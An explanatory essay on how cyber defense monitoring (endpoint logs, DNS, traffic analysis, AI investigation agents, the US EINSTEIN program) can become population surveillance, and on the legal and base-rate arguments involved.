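# When AI cyber defense monitoring becomes population surveillance

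## What cyber defense monitoring records, and when it counts as surveillance

Cyber defense monitoring is the continuous recording and analysis of activity on computers and networks to find attacks, ideally while they are still under way. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual definition, which is still useful. It describes intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of incidents, which are violations or imminent threats of violation of security policy. The bulletin summarises NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). The guide has no successor because NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but later retired the draft.

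Cyber defense monitoring relies on telemetry, the records that devices and networks automatically produce about their own activity. The most common kind is the event log. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, defines event logs as "records of system occurrences". Most of the recorded events are innocent, but defenders need them because an intruder with a stolen password logs in much as the password's owner does. To spot the theft, a defender needs records of the owner's ordinary logins too. Enough telemetry about enough people can amount to population surveillance, which is the routine recording of the activity of people suspected of nothing, kept in a form that someone can search by person.

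### One page visit, four observers

Suppose an employee visits the Alcoholics Anonymous website on a work laptop at lunch. The site is public, but the fact that a particular person visited it should not be. The example comes from *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

The laptop is an endpoint, a device at the edge of a network. According to Radack, security software on an endpoint can record running programs, application activity, opened and altered files, configuration changes and the machine's network traffic. The software also runs where data is unencrypted, so a vendor can build it to log the contents of a web page. The government guidance *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* ranks endpoint logs first among those an organisation should send to its SIEM (security information and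 event management system), the central store where analysts compare logs from many sources.

Before connecting to a site, the browser looks up its numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The laptop sends the site's full name to a server called a recursive resolver. Whoever runs the resolver can see that name and the address of the machine that sent the request, but not the page. Many companies run their own resolver. At home, the internet provider usually runs it, unless the user has switched to a public service such as Google's or Cloudflare's. A single page can trigger dozens more lookups for embedded images and scripts. Encrypting the lookup hides it from others on the network path but not from the resolver's operator. Wicinski points out that encryption may even give the operator some extra data for linking one query to the next.

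TLS, the encryption behind the browser's padlock, hides the contents of a page from the internet provider. The provider can still keep a flow record, which summarizes the connection's addresses, ports (numbers that indicate the type of service), times and volume of data. People in an office usually share one source address with the whole company, while the source address of a home connection points to a household.

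Browsers have also long sent the site's name unencrypted in their opening message. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies how to encrypt that name. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced its publication in March. When several sites share a hosting provider's servers, the encryption hides which one the user wants. An observer can still learn the name from an unencrypted DNS lookup, or from a server address that belongs to only one site.

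The shape of the traffic may also reveal which website someone visits. In *When Handshakes Go Dark*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise websites from packet lengths and directions and the header fields that stay readable, without the site name, IP addresses or port numbers. On connections captured from a national research and education backbone, the model identified the right site out of 51 in 94.6% of cases. Over QUIC, a newer protocol that hides more of a connection's control information, it was right in 83.5% of cases among 16 sites. These tests were easier than a provider's task in that every connection belonged to a listed site and the training examples came from the same collection, but a provider also has the IP addresses to work with.

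The fourth observer is the organisation's gateway, where its network meets the internet. Without decryption, the gateway's operator can record about as much as the provider, but can also tell the laptops apart. Many organisations also use TLS inspection. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), a notice from the US civilian cyber agency, defines this as decrypting traffic, inspecting it and encrypting it again. It works because the company controls the laptop and can set it to accept the gateway's certificate in place of the website's. Microsoft's documentation for its inspection product lists malware detection, data loss prevention (stopping confidential material from leaving) and prompt inspection among the uses. The new standard for hiding site names does not stop any of this because, as Rescorla and colleagues note, a managed organisation may switch the feature off or intercept the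 connection.

| Observer | Site name | Page and typed text | Record points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the laptop | Yes | Yes, if built to log them | The logged-in user |
| DNS resolver | Yes | No | The address that asked |
| Internet provider | Usually; otherwise often by inference | No | The company, or a household |
| Gateway without decryption | Usually; otherwise often by inference | No | The laptop |
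| Gateway with decryption | Yes | Yes | The laptop, often the user |

The third column covers content, meaning what a message says. Nearly everything else is metadata, which shows who communicated with whom, when, from where and how much. A flow record holds only metadata. A packet capture is a full copy of network traffic, so it includes any content that was unencrypted where the copy was made. If a web page is encrypted in transit, a capture made inside a decrypting gateway contains the readable page, but a capture made at the internet provider does not.

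### Signatures and anomalies

Signature detection searches traffic or files for patterns known to belong to attacks, such as a byte sequence from a piece of malware or the address of a server that criminals control. It needs no history of the people whose traffic it examines. A sensor can compare a packet with its list and discard the packet if nothing matches. The method misses attacks that nobody has catalogued, and content patterns are of little use once the content is encrypted. Experiments by Guan and colleagues give an idea of how much encryption matters. On a malware dataset in which 98.9% of the traffic was unencrypted, a model that read raw bytes beat one that used only packet lengths and directions by 7 percentage points. On encrypted web traffic, the model that used lengths and directions won by nearly 18 points, though the task had also changed from sorting malware to identifying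 websites.

Anomaly detection learns what is normal and flags departures from it, so it can catch an attack that no one has seen before. One class of system in Radack's survey does this with traffic flows, and would flag, for instance, an office computer that begins to act as a server. But anomaly detection learns what is normal from records of people who did nothing wrong, and unusual behavior isn't always hostile. Someone who changes jobs or starts working nights also departs from their usual pattern, and an analyst then examines their records.

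Alerts and logs sometimes go outside the organisation that made them, to bodies such as national CERTs and fusion centers. A national CERT is a country's computer emergency response team, which warns of attacks and helps to handle them, often as part of a larger cyber agency. The American one ran EINSTEIN, which monitors traffic at the gateways of federal agencies. A fusion center is a US state or city office where police, federal agencies and others pool intelligence. The same line of a log can help CERT staff, who mostly need to know which machine is infected, and police, who usually want to know who was using it.

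### Tene's case against the older legal lines

Surveillance law has mostly classified monitoring by the kind of data and when it is captured. Omer Tene (2014), in *A New Harm Matrix for Cybersecurity Surveillance*, describes US law at the time. To intercept content, police needed probable cause and had to show that normal investigative methods had failed or were unlikely to work. Metadata only had to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The requirements were also lower for accessing stored communications than for intercepting live ones. Unlawful interception of content carried up to five years in prison, and the other violations carried up to one.

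Tene argues that this ranking is a poor guide to harm. A person's contacts, movements and browsing history may reveal more than the words of their messages, and they are harder to disguise than a message, which anyone can encrypt. The boundary between content and other data has also blurred. A web address is technically not content, yet the address of a news article often includes its headline. Live interception that keeps nothing leaves a smaller trace than stored records that officials can consult for years.

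Cyber defense poses a further difficulty because attack code can sit in any layer of a communication. A defender restricted to metadata would miss attack code hidden in the content, and attackers would soon learn to put it there. Tene cites the US government's privacy assessment of the third version of EINSTEIN, which allowed for matching signatures against any part of a packet, including the payload.

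He proposes to sort monitoring by purpose instead, with separate rules for collecting evidence, gathering intelligence and defending networks. Under these rules, a defensive scanner could examine content because it looks only for malicious code, not meaning. He compares it to analysts who know no English searching English letters for signs of an attack. He argues that legal protection should begin when the system "zooms in" on an individual. Until then, he considers the intrusion slight, much like a drug dog's sniff at a suitcase, which the US Supreme Court held was not a search. He would also require that defensive monitoring be kept separate from policing and intelligence work, and that data be retained very briefly, for milliseconds if possible.

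The argument about content and metadata is convincing. In the page visit example, the name of the site is metadata, and it is the one fact the employee would want to keep private. The claim about zooming in is weaker. Tene even suggests that collecting a whole nation's phone metadata intrudes less on any one person than a device that logs a single suspect's calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog whose report he quotes in a footnote, took the opposite view of the same program and found that rules on use could not fully cure the harm of collecting nearly everyone's records. The board's view is stronger, because once the records are stored, an official who had no part in collecting them can decide years later to zoom in, for a reason nobody had in mind when they were collected.

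Keeping data for only milliseconds would answer the objection, and this is at least conceivable for signature detection, but anomaly detection needs a record of past activity. Tene concedes that engineers may call real-time analysis impossible without some storage, and that any automated system will flag innocent people, whose messages a human analyst then reads. His example of analysts who don't speak English is also dated, because data loss prevention software often has to work out what a text is about before allowing it to be sent outside the organization.

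### Four measures

Tene ends by proposing factors to replace the old categories, among them who does the monitoring, which networks it protects, its purpose, how automated it is and how long the data are kept. Four similar measures are enough to place most systems on a scale from cyber defense to population surveillance. Monitoring moves toward population surveillance as it rises on any of them.

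- Whose activity it covers: an organisation's own machines, its staff, its customers, or everyone who uses a country's networks.
- How much it records, from an alert when a signature matches, through flow records and DNS queries, to full packet capture with the content decrypted.
- Whether someone can search the records by person, and for how long. Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* gives the US federal baseline as six months of logs ready to search and a year retrievable.
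- What else the operator may use the records for. This is where the identity of the operator matters most, since a police force can do things with a log that a software company cannot.

The third measure is easy to misjudge because a store of DNS queries can often be searched by person even after names are removed. Wicinski cites an experiment that tried to recognise web users from one day to the next by their lookups alone. It got 73.1% of the day-to-day links right, counting both users it correctly matched and users it correctly reported as absent. That is far less reliable than an account number. Leaving out the address of the person who asked is a much stronger protection than removing names. Some services that archive DNS answers for security research do this, and according to Wicinski the better-known ones do it for privacy. Such an archive can show which addresses a suspicious domain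 has used but is nearly useless for finding out what one person did.

When a retailer monitors its own servers, for example, the monitoring covers the staff who run them and the customers who visit the shop. It records logins, running programs, file changes and the requests that customers send to the retailer anyway. Analysts can search the records by account, perhaps for a year, and they use the results to find break-ins. This monitoring rates low on the first measure and moderate on the next two. Its rating on the fourth depends on whether a manager may ask the security team when a certain employee logged in last Friday. If the retailer also decrypts staff web traffic at its gateway and keeps the logs, an employee's lunchtime visit to the Alcoholics Anonymous website is stored with their name in a searchable log. An employer can do more to its staff than show them annoying advertisements,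 which Tene says is the worst Google can do to a user. Tene gives that limit on Google's power as the reason for considering private monitoring the lesser worry.

A state that monitors a national backbone, the main lines that carry a country's long-distance traffic, covers nearly everyone, and hardly anyone can opt out. Encryption hides most content, but the 51-site test by Guan and colleagues used traffic from this kind of backbone. The records can be searched by IP address, and a provider's customer files can link that address to a household. The same state runs the police and the intelligence services, so the fourth measure depends entirely on the law and on whether officials follow it.

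Even so, covering a whole population does not by itself make monitoring surveillance. If a backbone sensor checks passing traffic against a list of signatures, keeps the matches and discards the rest, no one can use it to find out what a given citizen did last month. But if its operators want to train it to recognize normal traffic, they will need to keep some of the traffic it would otherwise discard.

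## Why detection systems ask for so much data

Operators keep ordinary traffic because no ready-made description of normal traffic fits every network. Each network has its own users, layout and internet provider. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public collections of network traffic, explains that the same attack can therefore look different on two networks, and that alarming traffic on one may be routine on the other. A detector therefore has to learn from the network it protects. It also has to keep learning, because a model trained on old traffic slowly gets worse as people connect new devices and install new applications.

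For some attacks, the baseline has to describe a person's habits. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, quotes a list by James P. Anderson, whose 1980 report is the usual starting point for histories of the field. To catch "masqueraders", intruders who use somebody else's account, Anderson suggested looking for use outside normal hours, unusually frequent use, unusual amounts of data, and unusual choices of programs or files. To recognize these signs, a security team needs a record of when the account's owner works, how much they read, and which programs they open.

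### Connected records and old ones

A single log line rarely proves an attack. For example, the record of a new file may identify the program that created it only by a process number, so the analyst needs a second record to learn which program had that number. This example comes from *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026), which tests how well AI agents investigate intrusions. Of the attack steps that its complete logs could prove, 70.1% required at least two records.

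An attack can also touch many machines. In November 2021 an intruder broke into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research center at the University of Illinois, through an account that had no password. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the attack in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* The intruder got in at 3:42 a.m. without setting off an alert. Two minutes later the hijacked server scanned 250 outside machines within five seconds, which triggered an alert. Meanwhile the intruder was probing at least 35 other machines inside the center. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. The team needed records covering all the other machines to learn which ones the intruder had tried.

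Once investigators know what an attack looks like, they also want to search the past for it. Yang and colleagues searched all of the center's connection logs from 2021 for the intruder's IP address. About a month before the break-in, the same address had scanned the center on five different days. The scans reached at least 175 machines, including the one the intruder later took over, but raised only five alerts at the time, too few to stand out. Nobody could have known in advance that those log entries would matter, so the center had to keep everyone's entries to still have them in November.

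The center deletes its connection logs after two years because they take up so much space. Until then, the logs provide details that the alerts omit. When one address scans 200 machines, the monitoring tool writes a single alert and drops the list of targets. Yang and colleagues used the connection logs to raise the number of target addresses they could identify from about 18,000 to 69,000.

Investigations are also slow. Among 28 attacks after 2016 for which the center had dates, the investigation took 53 days on average and 253 days at the longest. Logs deleted after a month would often be gone before the investigation ended, unless someone had saved a copy at the start. But the useful records in the database case were only about a month old when the break-in happened, so that case only weakly supports keeping records for two years.

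### How an AI agent follows a lead

Many organisations have a security operations center, a team that monitors and investigates alerts. A language-model agent can do much of the investigating. It queries the logs and uses the results to choose its next query. In the test by Wang and colleagues, each agent started with three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from ordinary background activity, without being told which was which.

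One scenario reconstructed a 2019 attack by the hacking group APT27. Given a web request as its lead, an agent searched for other activity from the same address and found a later request that sent data to a page called error2.aspx. Endpoint records showed that the web server's own process had created that file. The agent then followed the links between parent and child processes to the programs that ran next, including thinprobe.exe, which had opened an outbound connection. It matched that connection to an encrypted session in the network log and recognised that a certificate check at around the same time was unrelated to the attack.

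In a real organisation, tracing an attack often leads to a person's account too. Yang and colleagues compared eleven successful attacks at NCSA with the alerts from the same days, and in seven of the attacks the intruder had come in through an existing user account. An investigator then has to go through what the account did and separate the intruder's actions from the owner's.

Each step of such a search brings back records of people who have nothing to do with the attack. Wang and colleagues let an agent see at most 100,000 records in one investigation. The ten scenarios in their main study each held between 109,000 and 231,000 records, of which fewer than one in a thousand came from the attack. An agent that reached the limit could have seen from 43% to 92% of the log.

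### What the logs could prove and what the agents found

The benchmark measures separately what each kind of record contributes. Wang and colleagues began with 6,217 reports on advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who remain inside a network. They built 56 attack scenarios from a selection of these reports and generated 16.4 million log records, nearly all of them normal background activity. For each attacker action, they wrote a rule specifying which combinations of records would be enough to prove that it had happened.

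They then removed records in different ways and checked which actions they could still prove from the rest. Applying seven conditions wherever they fitted a scenario gave 370 cases. The main study used ten scenarios with 76 attack actions, and the table shows the share of eligible actions that the logs could support.

| Condition | What the investigator can search | Actions the logs could support |
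|---|---|---|
| Full telemetry | Everything | 97.3% |
| Endpoint-only | Endpoint records, including connections that endpoints logged themselves | 85.3% |
| Network-only | Records from network sensors | 37.3% |
| Tiered retention | 8 hours of endpoint records, 6 of network and application records, 4 from the network's perimeter | 65.3% |
| Sampling | Endpoint records and about half of the network and perimeter event groups | 94.7% |
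| Targeted suppression | Everything except the records needed to prove one chosen action | 85.3% |
| Matched removal | Everything except an equal number of background records | 97.3% |

Either endpoint records or network records alone were enough to prove 25.3% of the actions. By subtraction, 60% were provable only from endpoint records and 12% only from network records. These three groups add up to the 97.3% of actions that were provable, so no proof in the study required combining the two kinds of record. For a defender who already has good endpoint records, adding network monitoring would make another 12% of the actions provable.

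That supports narrower collection, but only to a limited extent. Some devices cannot run endpoint software, so network monitoring may be the only way to see an intruder on them. Endpoint records are also more revealing than network records, since they can include the pages people read and what they type. An organisation that drops network monitoring but keeps endpoint logs therefore has fewer records but still holds the most personal ones.

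The figures for sampling and retention need more caution. The sampling condition kept all endpoint records and kept or dropped related network records as a group. Ordinary packet sampling can leave only fragments of a connection, so the 94.7% probably overstates how well it would do. The retention windows lasted from four to eight hours. In the ten scenarios, the typical attack took less than five hours from first action to last, and the longest took just under a day. The drop to 65.3% shows that deleting records during an attack destroys evidence, but not how much an investigator would lose under a cap of three months or a year. The records are also synthetic, so the background is only as varied as the templates that produced it. There are so few actions that a single one changes the result by more than a percentage point.

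Averaged over eleven models and all seven conditions, the agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the actions provable from the available records. Individual models ranged from 18.3% for MiniMax-M2 to 75.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With full telemetry, running only the queries supplied with the three leads retrieved enough evidence for 16.4% of provable actions. GPT-6 Astra continued from there and reached 80.3%. The agents left much of the evidence they retrieved out of their reports, which cited enough to support only 25.0% of provable actions.

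In the cases that all eleven models worked on, the logs contained enough evidence to prove 81.8% of the attack actions. The agents found proof for 44.3% of those, or about 36% of all actions, and cited it for about 20%. More actions went unproven because the agents missed evidence in the logs than because the logs lacked it. Improving the investigation would have helped more than collecting more data, especially for the weaker models.

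More data can hinder an investigation. Wang and colleagues selected actions for which full and endpoint-only telemetry contained the same relevant evidence. All five GPT models found proof for more of these actions without the network records, while MiniMax-M3 found proof for fewer, falling from 62.5% to 40.6%. In one endpoint-only run, an agent queried a web log that did not exist in that condition and never retrieved the endpoint records that would have proved its case. The direction of the change depended on which attacks were included in the comparison, so the result does not justify switching off network sensors. But it undercuts the assumption that an extra source of logs automatically improves an investigation.

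### The base-rate problem

Investigations start from alarms, and most alarms are false for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the detector. Axelsson worked it out in 1999 from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

The left side is the probability that an alarm is genuine. On the right, P(alarm | attack) is the detection rate, the share of malicious events that set off an alarm. P(attack) is the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. P(alarm) is the share of all events that set off an alarm, rightly or wrongly, and it has two parts:

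P(alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)

Suppose a large network produces a billion events a day and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 10 million. A detector that catches 99% of malicious events raises 99 true alarms. If it also raises an alarm on 1 in 100,000 harmless events, which would be an excellent result, it produces about 10,000 false alarms a day. About 1% of its roughly 10,100 daily alarms are then genuine.

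The false-alarm rate matters more than the detection rate, since perfect detection would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the system can raise only about as many false alarms as true ones, or about 100 per billion events.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
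| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 99% |

Axelsson's example was a small office with a few tens of workstations. He assumed it produced a million log records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion record and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, about two thirds of its alarms would be true. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only around 2% would be true, and he expected the person in charge to be ignoring all the alarms by then. He doubted that even signature-like methods could achieve a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching most attacks.

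At the same false-alarm rate, two thirds of the alarms are true in Axelsson's office but only 1% are true on the billion-event network, because the larger network has a thousand times as many events but only five times as many malicious ones. When monitoring spreads from a likely target to a whole population, most of the activity it adds tends to be harmless, so each alarm becomes less trustworthy unless the detector improves in proportion. Axelsson expected the problem to grow over time anyway, because faster computers would produce more log data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

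The numbers in both examples are assumptions, and the calculation treats every event as a separate decision. Real systems can do better by judging events in groups. Suppose the billion events come from a million machines, ten of which are compromised, and the detector makes one decision per machine per day. The base rate rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. Half of the alarms would then be true at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times higher than the rate needed before. But to judge a machine's whole day, the system has to group that day's records by machine, and for a laptop that usually means grouping them by user. Grouping events is one of the better ways to reduce false alarms, but it also makes the stored records easier to search by person.

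### Fourteen million real alerts

Yang and colleagues could check how this works in practice because NCSA gave them access to its alerts. The center has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Only 1,114 of them, roughly 0.01%, were from successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the one break-in at the database server.

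Another 27% of the alerts were failed attempts, mostly scans. About 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) had already heard from practitioners that benign triggers account for most of what people call false alarms.

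A benign trigger is a different problem from a detector's random errors. In many cases, more traffic data, such as people's browsing history, would not help explain it because the missing fact is about the organization. Nearly 2.7 million of the alerts at NCSA came from outside firms that were testing the center's defenses by arrangement, and a list of those firms' addresses was enough to explain them. About 2.5 million more mostly reported failures in the logging system itself.

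Other alerts do lead to people. The researchers found 384 addresses inside the center that had set off scanning alerts without an obvious reason. Some were running programs that collect web pages, and others were scanners that another department had set up without properly telling the security team. In monitoring data, a researcher's web scraper can look like an intruder mapping the network. Someone has to find out what the machine was doing, and for whom, before dismissing the alert.

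An alert may contain little more than a time, a category and some IP addresses, but investigating it exposes more. An analyst looks through the person's logins, running programs and connections, and may find things unrelated to security. For example, an analyst checking an odd connection at lunchtime could see that a colleague's laptop had connected to the Alcoholics Anonymous website. Even if the alert turns out to be a false alarm, the analyst has still seen this.

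Until now, staff shortages have limited how often this happens. Even after NCSA's systems had blocked some attacks automatically, almost 14,000 alerts a day remained, or about 1,500 for each member of the team. People cannot open the records behind all of those alerts, but AI agents might be able to. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the models typically took 3 to 15 minutes per investigation, and an operator can run many investigations at once. If a detector produced 10,000 false alarms a day, each about a different person, agents that investigated every one would go through the records of more than 3.6 million innocent people in a year.

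Under Tene's standard, intrusion begins when a system focuses on an individual, so an agent that investigates every lead intrudes constantly. People may mind less when software reads their records than when a colleague does. But the agent's report goes to an analyst, and it can name the person even if the lead is false.

The NCSA data also give a reason to collect more. Four of the eleven attacks raised no relevant network alert. In each, the intruder had taken over a user's account and then did something quiet, such as copying a small amount of data or sending a few phishing emails. Users discovered two of these four attacks, and other tools or outside contacts discovered the rest. A defender could fairly conclude that network alerts are not enough and that the center should watch logins and endpoints more closely. But Yang and colleagues mention another weakness. Researchers log in from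 all over the world, so a stolen account is hard to recognise when its owner has ignored the rule to turn on two-factor authentication. Enforcing that rule would make stolen passwords less useful without collecting more data about users' habits.

### The defenders' case

Attackers now use AI too, which strengthens the case for collecting records before an attack. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker built a malware laboratory. Several AI agents looked up new attack techniques in security research, tried malicious code against different security products and reported the results. Malware refined this way is likely to get past any signature its makers could test against, so defenders have to rely on a baseline of normal behavior.

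*AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, the National Academies' announcement of a rapid expert consultation, similarly reports that the experts expect AI to favor attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, skill and effort an attack takes. If an attack that once took weeks takes an afternoon, a defender who starts recording only after something looks wrong may start too late.

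On June 22, the heads of the main cyber agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned of a coming change in what AI can do for attackers and defenders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) says "the timeline is not years, it is months" and urges organisations to use AI in their own defense, including to "monitor unusual behavior".

The practical steps they give leaders are more modest than the warning might suggest: expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, deal with outdated equipment, tighten control over who can access what, and rehearse for incidents. None of these steps calls for wider data collection, though tighter access control and incident response both depend on some logging. GAO's other example also supports basic precautions. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial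 AI services to mount a widespread attack, and reportedly got into devices with stolen passwords because the devices had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders and also raised data privacy concerns about AI security tools. GAO's 16 policy options include both improving the sharing of threat information and closing gaps in protection against AI-related privacy risks. Another option would require a person to authorize consequential actions that an AI tool initiates. Depending on what counts as consequential, an agent might need approval to shut down an account but not to read everything in it.

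The defenders' strongest evidence shows that context can reduce false alarms. The hijacked database server at NCSA accounted for 1,100 alerts in four hours, compared with 0.14 for the average machine. Yang and colleagues also scored each machine by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day, and the three successful attacks they could test all fell among the outliers. Three cases are too few to establish that the method works, but they illustrate why an analyst wants to see what else a machine has been doing before deciding about one alert.

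Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combines weak signals from many alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model detected all 592 attacks with two false positives, so more than 99% of its alarms were true. That share is far higher than any in the billion-event example, and it shows that at least one large organisation can overcome the base-rate problem.

However, the gain came from connecting alerts that other tools had already raised, so the experiment provides no evidence that the company should have recorded more raw activity. A model built this way also cannot find attacks that raised no alerts, like the four at NCSA. To group related alerts, it still needs records that can be linked to a machine or an account.

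More specific detection rules can prevent some unnecessary alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) cites research that attributes much of the unnecessary work in security operations centers to overly general rules. It also repeats the criticism that machine learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions, because they don't reduce the number of alerts the rules produce. For example, a rule that matches the exact request an attack sends will go off less often than one that matches any request to the same program. Writing the narrower rule requires knowledge of the attack, but it doesn't require keeping a longer history of what employees do.

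## Where the sensors sit, from one agency's gateway to a national network

How much a detection rule exposes also depends on where it runs. At one agency's gateway, even a badly written rule can only catch traffic to and from that agency. On a national backbone, the same rule would search the traffic of people who have never dealt with the agency. The five main points where defenders collect data differ in whose activity they cover and what defenders can read there.

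| Collection point | Whose activity it covers | What it can read | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency gateway | Staff, and outsiders who contact the agency | Flow records, plus content that is unencrypted or that the agency decrypts | Devices that reach the internet some other way |
| Internet provider or backbone | The provider's customers, or most of a country | Flow records and unencrypted content | Encrypted content, and traffic that stays inside one building |
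| Protective DNS server | Everyone whose devices use it | The names of sites | Pages, and connections that need no lookup |
| Endpoint agent (security software on a device) | Users of the devices that run it | Programs, files, and content before encryption | Devices that can't run it |
| AI company | Users of its models, wherever they are | Prompts, uploaded files and answers | Anything done without its models |

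A protective DNS server is a resolver with a blocklist. When a device asks for the address of a domain known to spread malware, the server withholds the real address, so the connection never starts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has offered such a service to public bodies since 2017, and CISA opened one to US federal agencies in 2022. The server has to see every name its users look up, but it can block attacks without keeping any of them. An operator who keeps them can later find the machines that visited a domain before anyone knew it was malicious. But the operator then also has a record of every site that every user has looked up, including lookups from home if a user's laptop uses the same server there.

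### How EINSTEIN grew

EINSTEIN has monitored traffic at agency gateways, at internet providers and through DNS. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, developed the first version in 2003 for agencies that chose to join. That version kept a flow record of each connection between an agency's network and the internet. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 2* (2008) includes a sample record, in which one computer contacts another on port 25, the port for email, and sends 10 packets totalling 600 bytes over about 45 seconds. DHS compares such a record to a phone company's record of a call. It also maintains that flow records contain no personal information, but that claim goes too far, because the address of a home connection points to a household.

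By 2008, the White House budget office had told all federal executive agencies to use the system, though DHS exempted the military and the intelligence agencies. The second version, from that year, added sensors that copied passing traffic and compared the copy with signatures of known attacks. The system kept any matching packets and related ones from the same connection, and promptly deleted the rest of the copy. DHS quotes NIST's example of a signature, an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. An attacker can get past a signature that looks for that name by renaming the file freepics2.exe.

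A match could expose a good deal of ordinary correspondence, because the system captured the whole email even when the malicious code was in an attachment. DHS expected that analysts would often need to open only the attachment, but attackers sometimes hide code in the body of a message, and then an analyst has to examine the body.

EINSTEIN 2 also had an anomaly detector, which compared flow records and alerts with a baseline of normal activity. DHS wrote in the same assessment that the sensors monitor only for predefined signatures. This fairly described how the system treated content, but it left out the flow records, which the system kept for up to three years, even for innocent connections.

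The third version, EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, moved the monitoring to internet providers and began to block attacks. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for EINSTEIN 3* (2013) explains the procedure. Each agency lists its IP addresses, and DHS and the provider check the list. DHS then gives the provider indicators, which are details that identify an attack, such as an IP address, a domain, an email header, a file or a string of characters. The provider turns the indicators into signatures and searches the agency's traffic, including the contents of packets, for matches. Each alert the provider sends to DHS identifies the agency and the indicator, and includes a flow record and a reference to any captured traffic.

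The provider could act on a match in two ways. It could redirect a lookup for a malicious domain to a safe server (sinkholing), so malware already inside an agency couldn't reach its controllers. It could also hold an infected email for up to 30 days while DHS analysts inspected it.

Some indicators were classified, which let the government use what its intelligence agencies knew about attackers without revealing it to them. As a result, the public could not check what the providers were searching for. The checks were internal. DHS approved every indicator, analysts had to remove personal details that didn't help explain a threat, and a privacy specialist reviewed the retained personal data every quarter.

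| Version | Position | What it added | What it stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | Agency gateways | Records of connections | Flow records |
| EINSTEIN 2 | Agency gateways | Signatures and anomaly detection | Flow records, alerts, and traffic related to a match |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | Internet providers | Blocking, partly with classified indicators | Alerts with flow records, captured traffic and quarantined email |

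Around 2019, CISA extended the system's records to include full web addresses and email headers where the sensors could read them. By September 2022, the first two versions covered 248 agencies with about 2.1 million users. That figure excludes people outside the agencies who email them or visit their websites, though their traffic passes the same sensors. DHS acknowledged in 2008 that the system would collect information from messages the public sends.

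### Consent by log-on banner

*Legality of Intrusion-Detection System to Protect Unclassified Computer Networks* (2009) sets out the government's legal case for scanning all this traffic. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued the opinion in August. It reaffirmed a longer opinion that Justice Department (2009) lawyers had written in January, under the previous president. The Office assumed that people generally have a legitimate expectation of privacy in the content of an email in transit over the internet, but not in the addressing information.

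For federal employees, the argument rests on a log-on banner or equivalent user agreement, which warns them that the government may monitor, intercept and search any communication on its systems for any lawful purpose. The Office reasoned that an employee who accepts those terms can't reasonably expect privacy from a system that looks for intrusions. The scan is therefore not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches.

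Outsiders who write to employees have not accepted a banner, so the Office relied on Supreme Court decisions about informants and bank records. Those decisions hold that a person who shares information with someone takes the risk that the recipient will pass it to the authorities. The Office reasoned that the sender has no constitutional complaint if the employee has agreed to monitoring. It applied this even when the sender writes to an employee's private webmail account without knowing that the recipient works for the government, as long as the employee opens the message on a government computer. In the Office's view, citizens who submit information to an agency's website have even less to complain of, because they know they are writing to the government.

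The Office also argued that even if the scan counted as a search, it would be reasonable under the "special needs" doctrine, which allows some warrantless searches that serve a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement. Justice Department lawyers (2009) reasoned that the government can consent to the internet provider's disclosure of this traffic because it is the provider's only customer for it.

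The argument about employees is solid as long as agencies show the banner and follow it, as the Office required. The argument about outsiders is weaker, because an informant reveals one conversation while EINSTEIN scans everyone's messages by default, and senders can hardly be said to have accepted a risk they don't know exists. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply its older decisions on bank and phone records automatically to a phone's location history. It didn't change its informant decisions, however, so the Office's conclusion about email may well stand.

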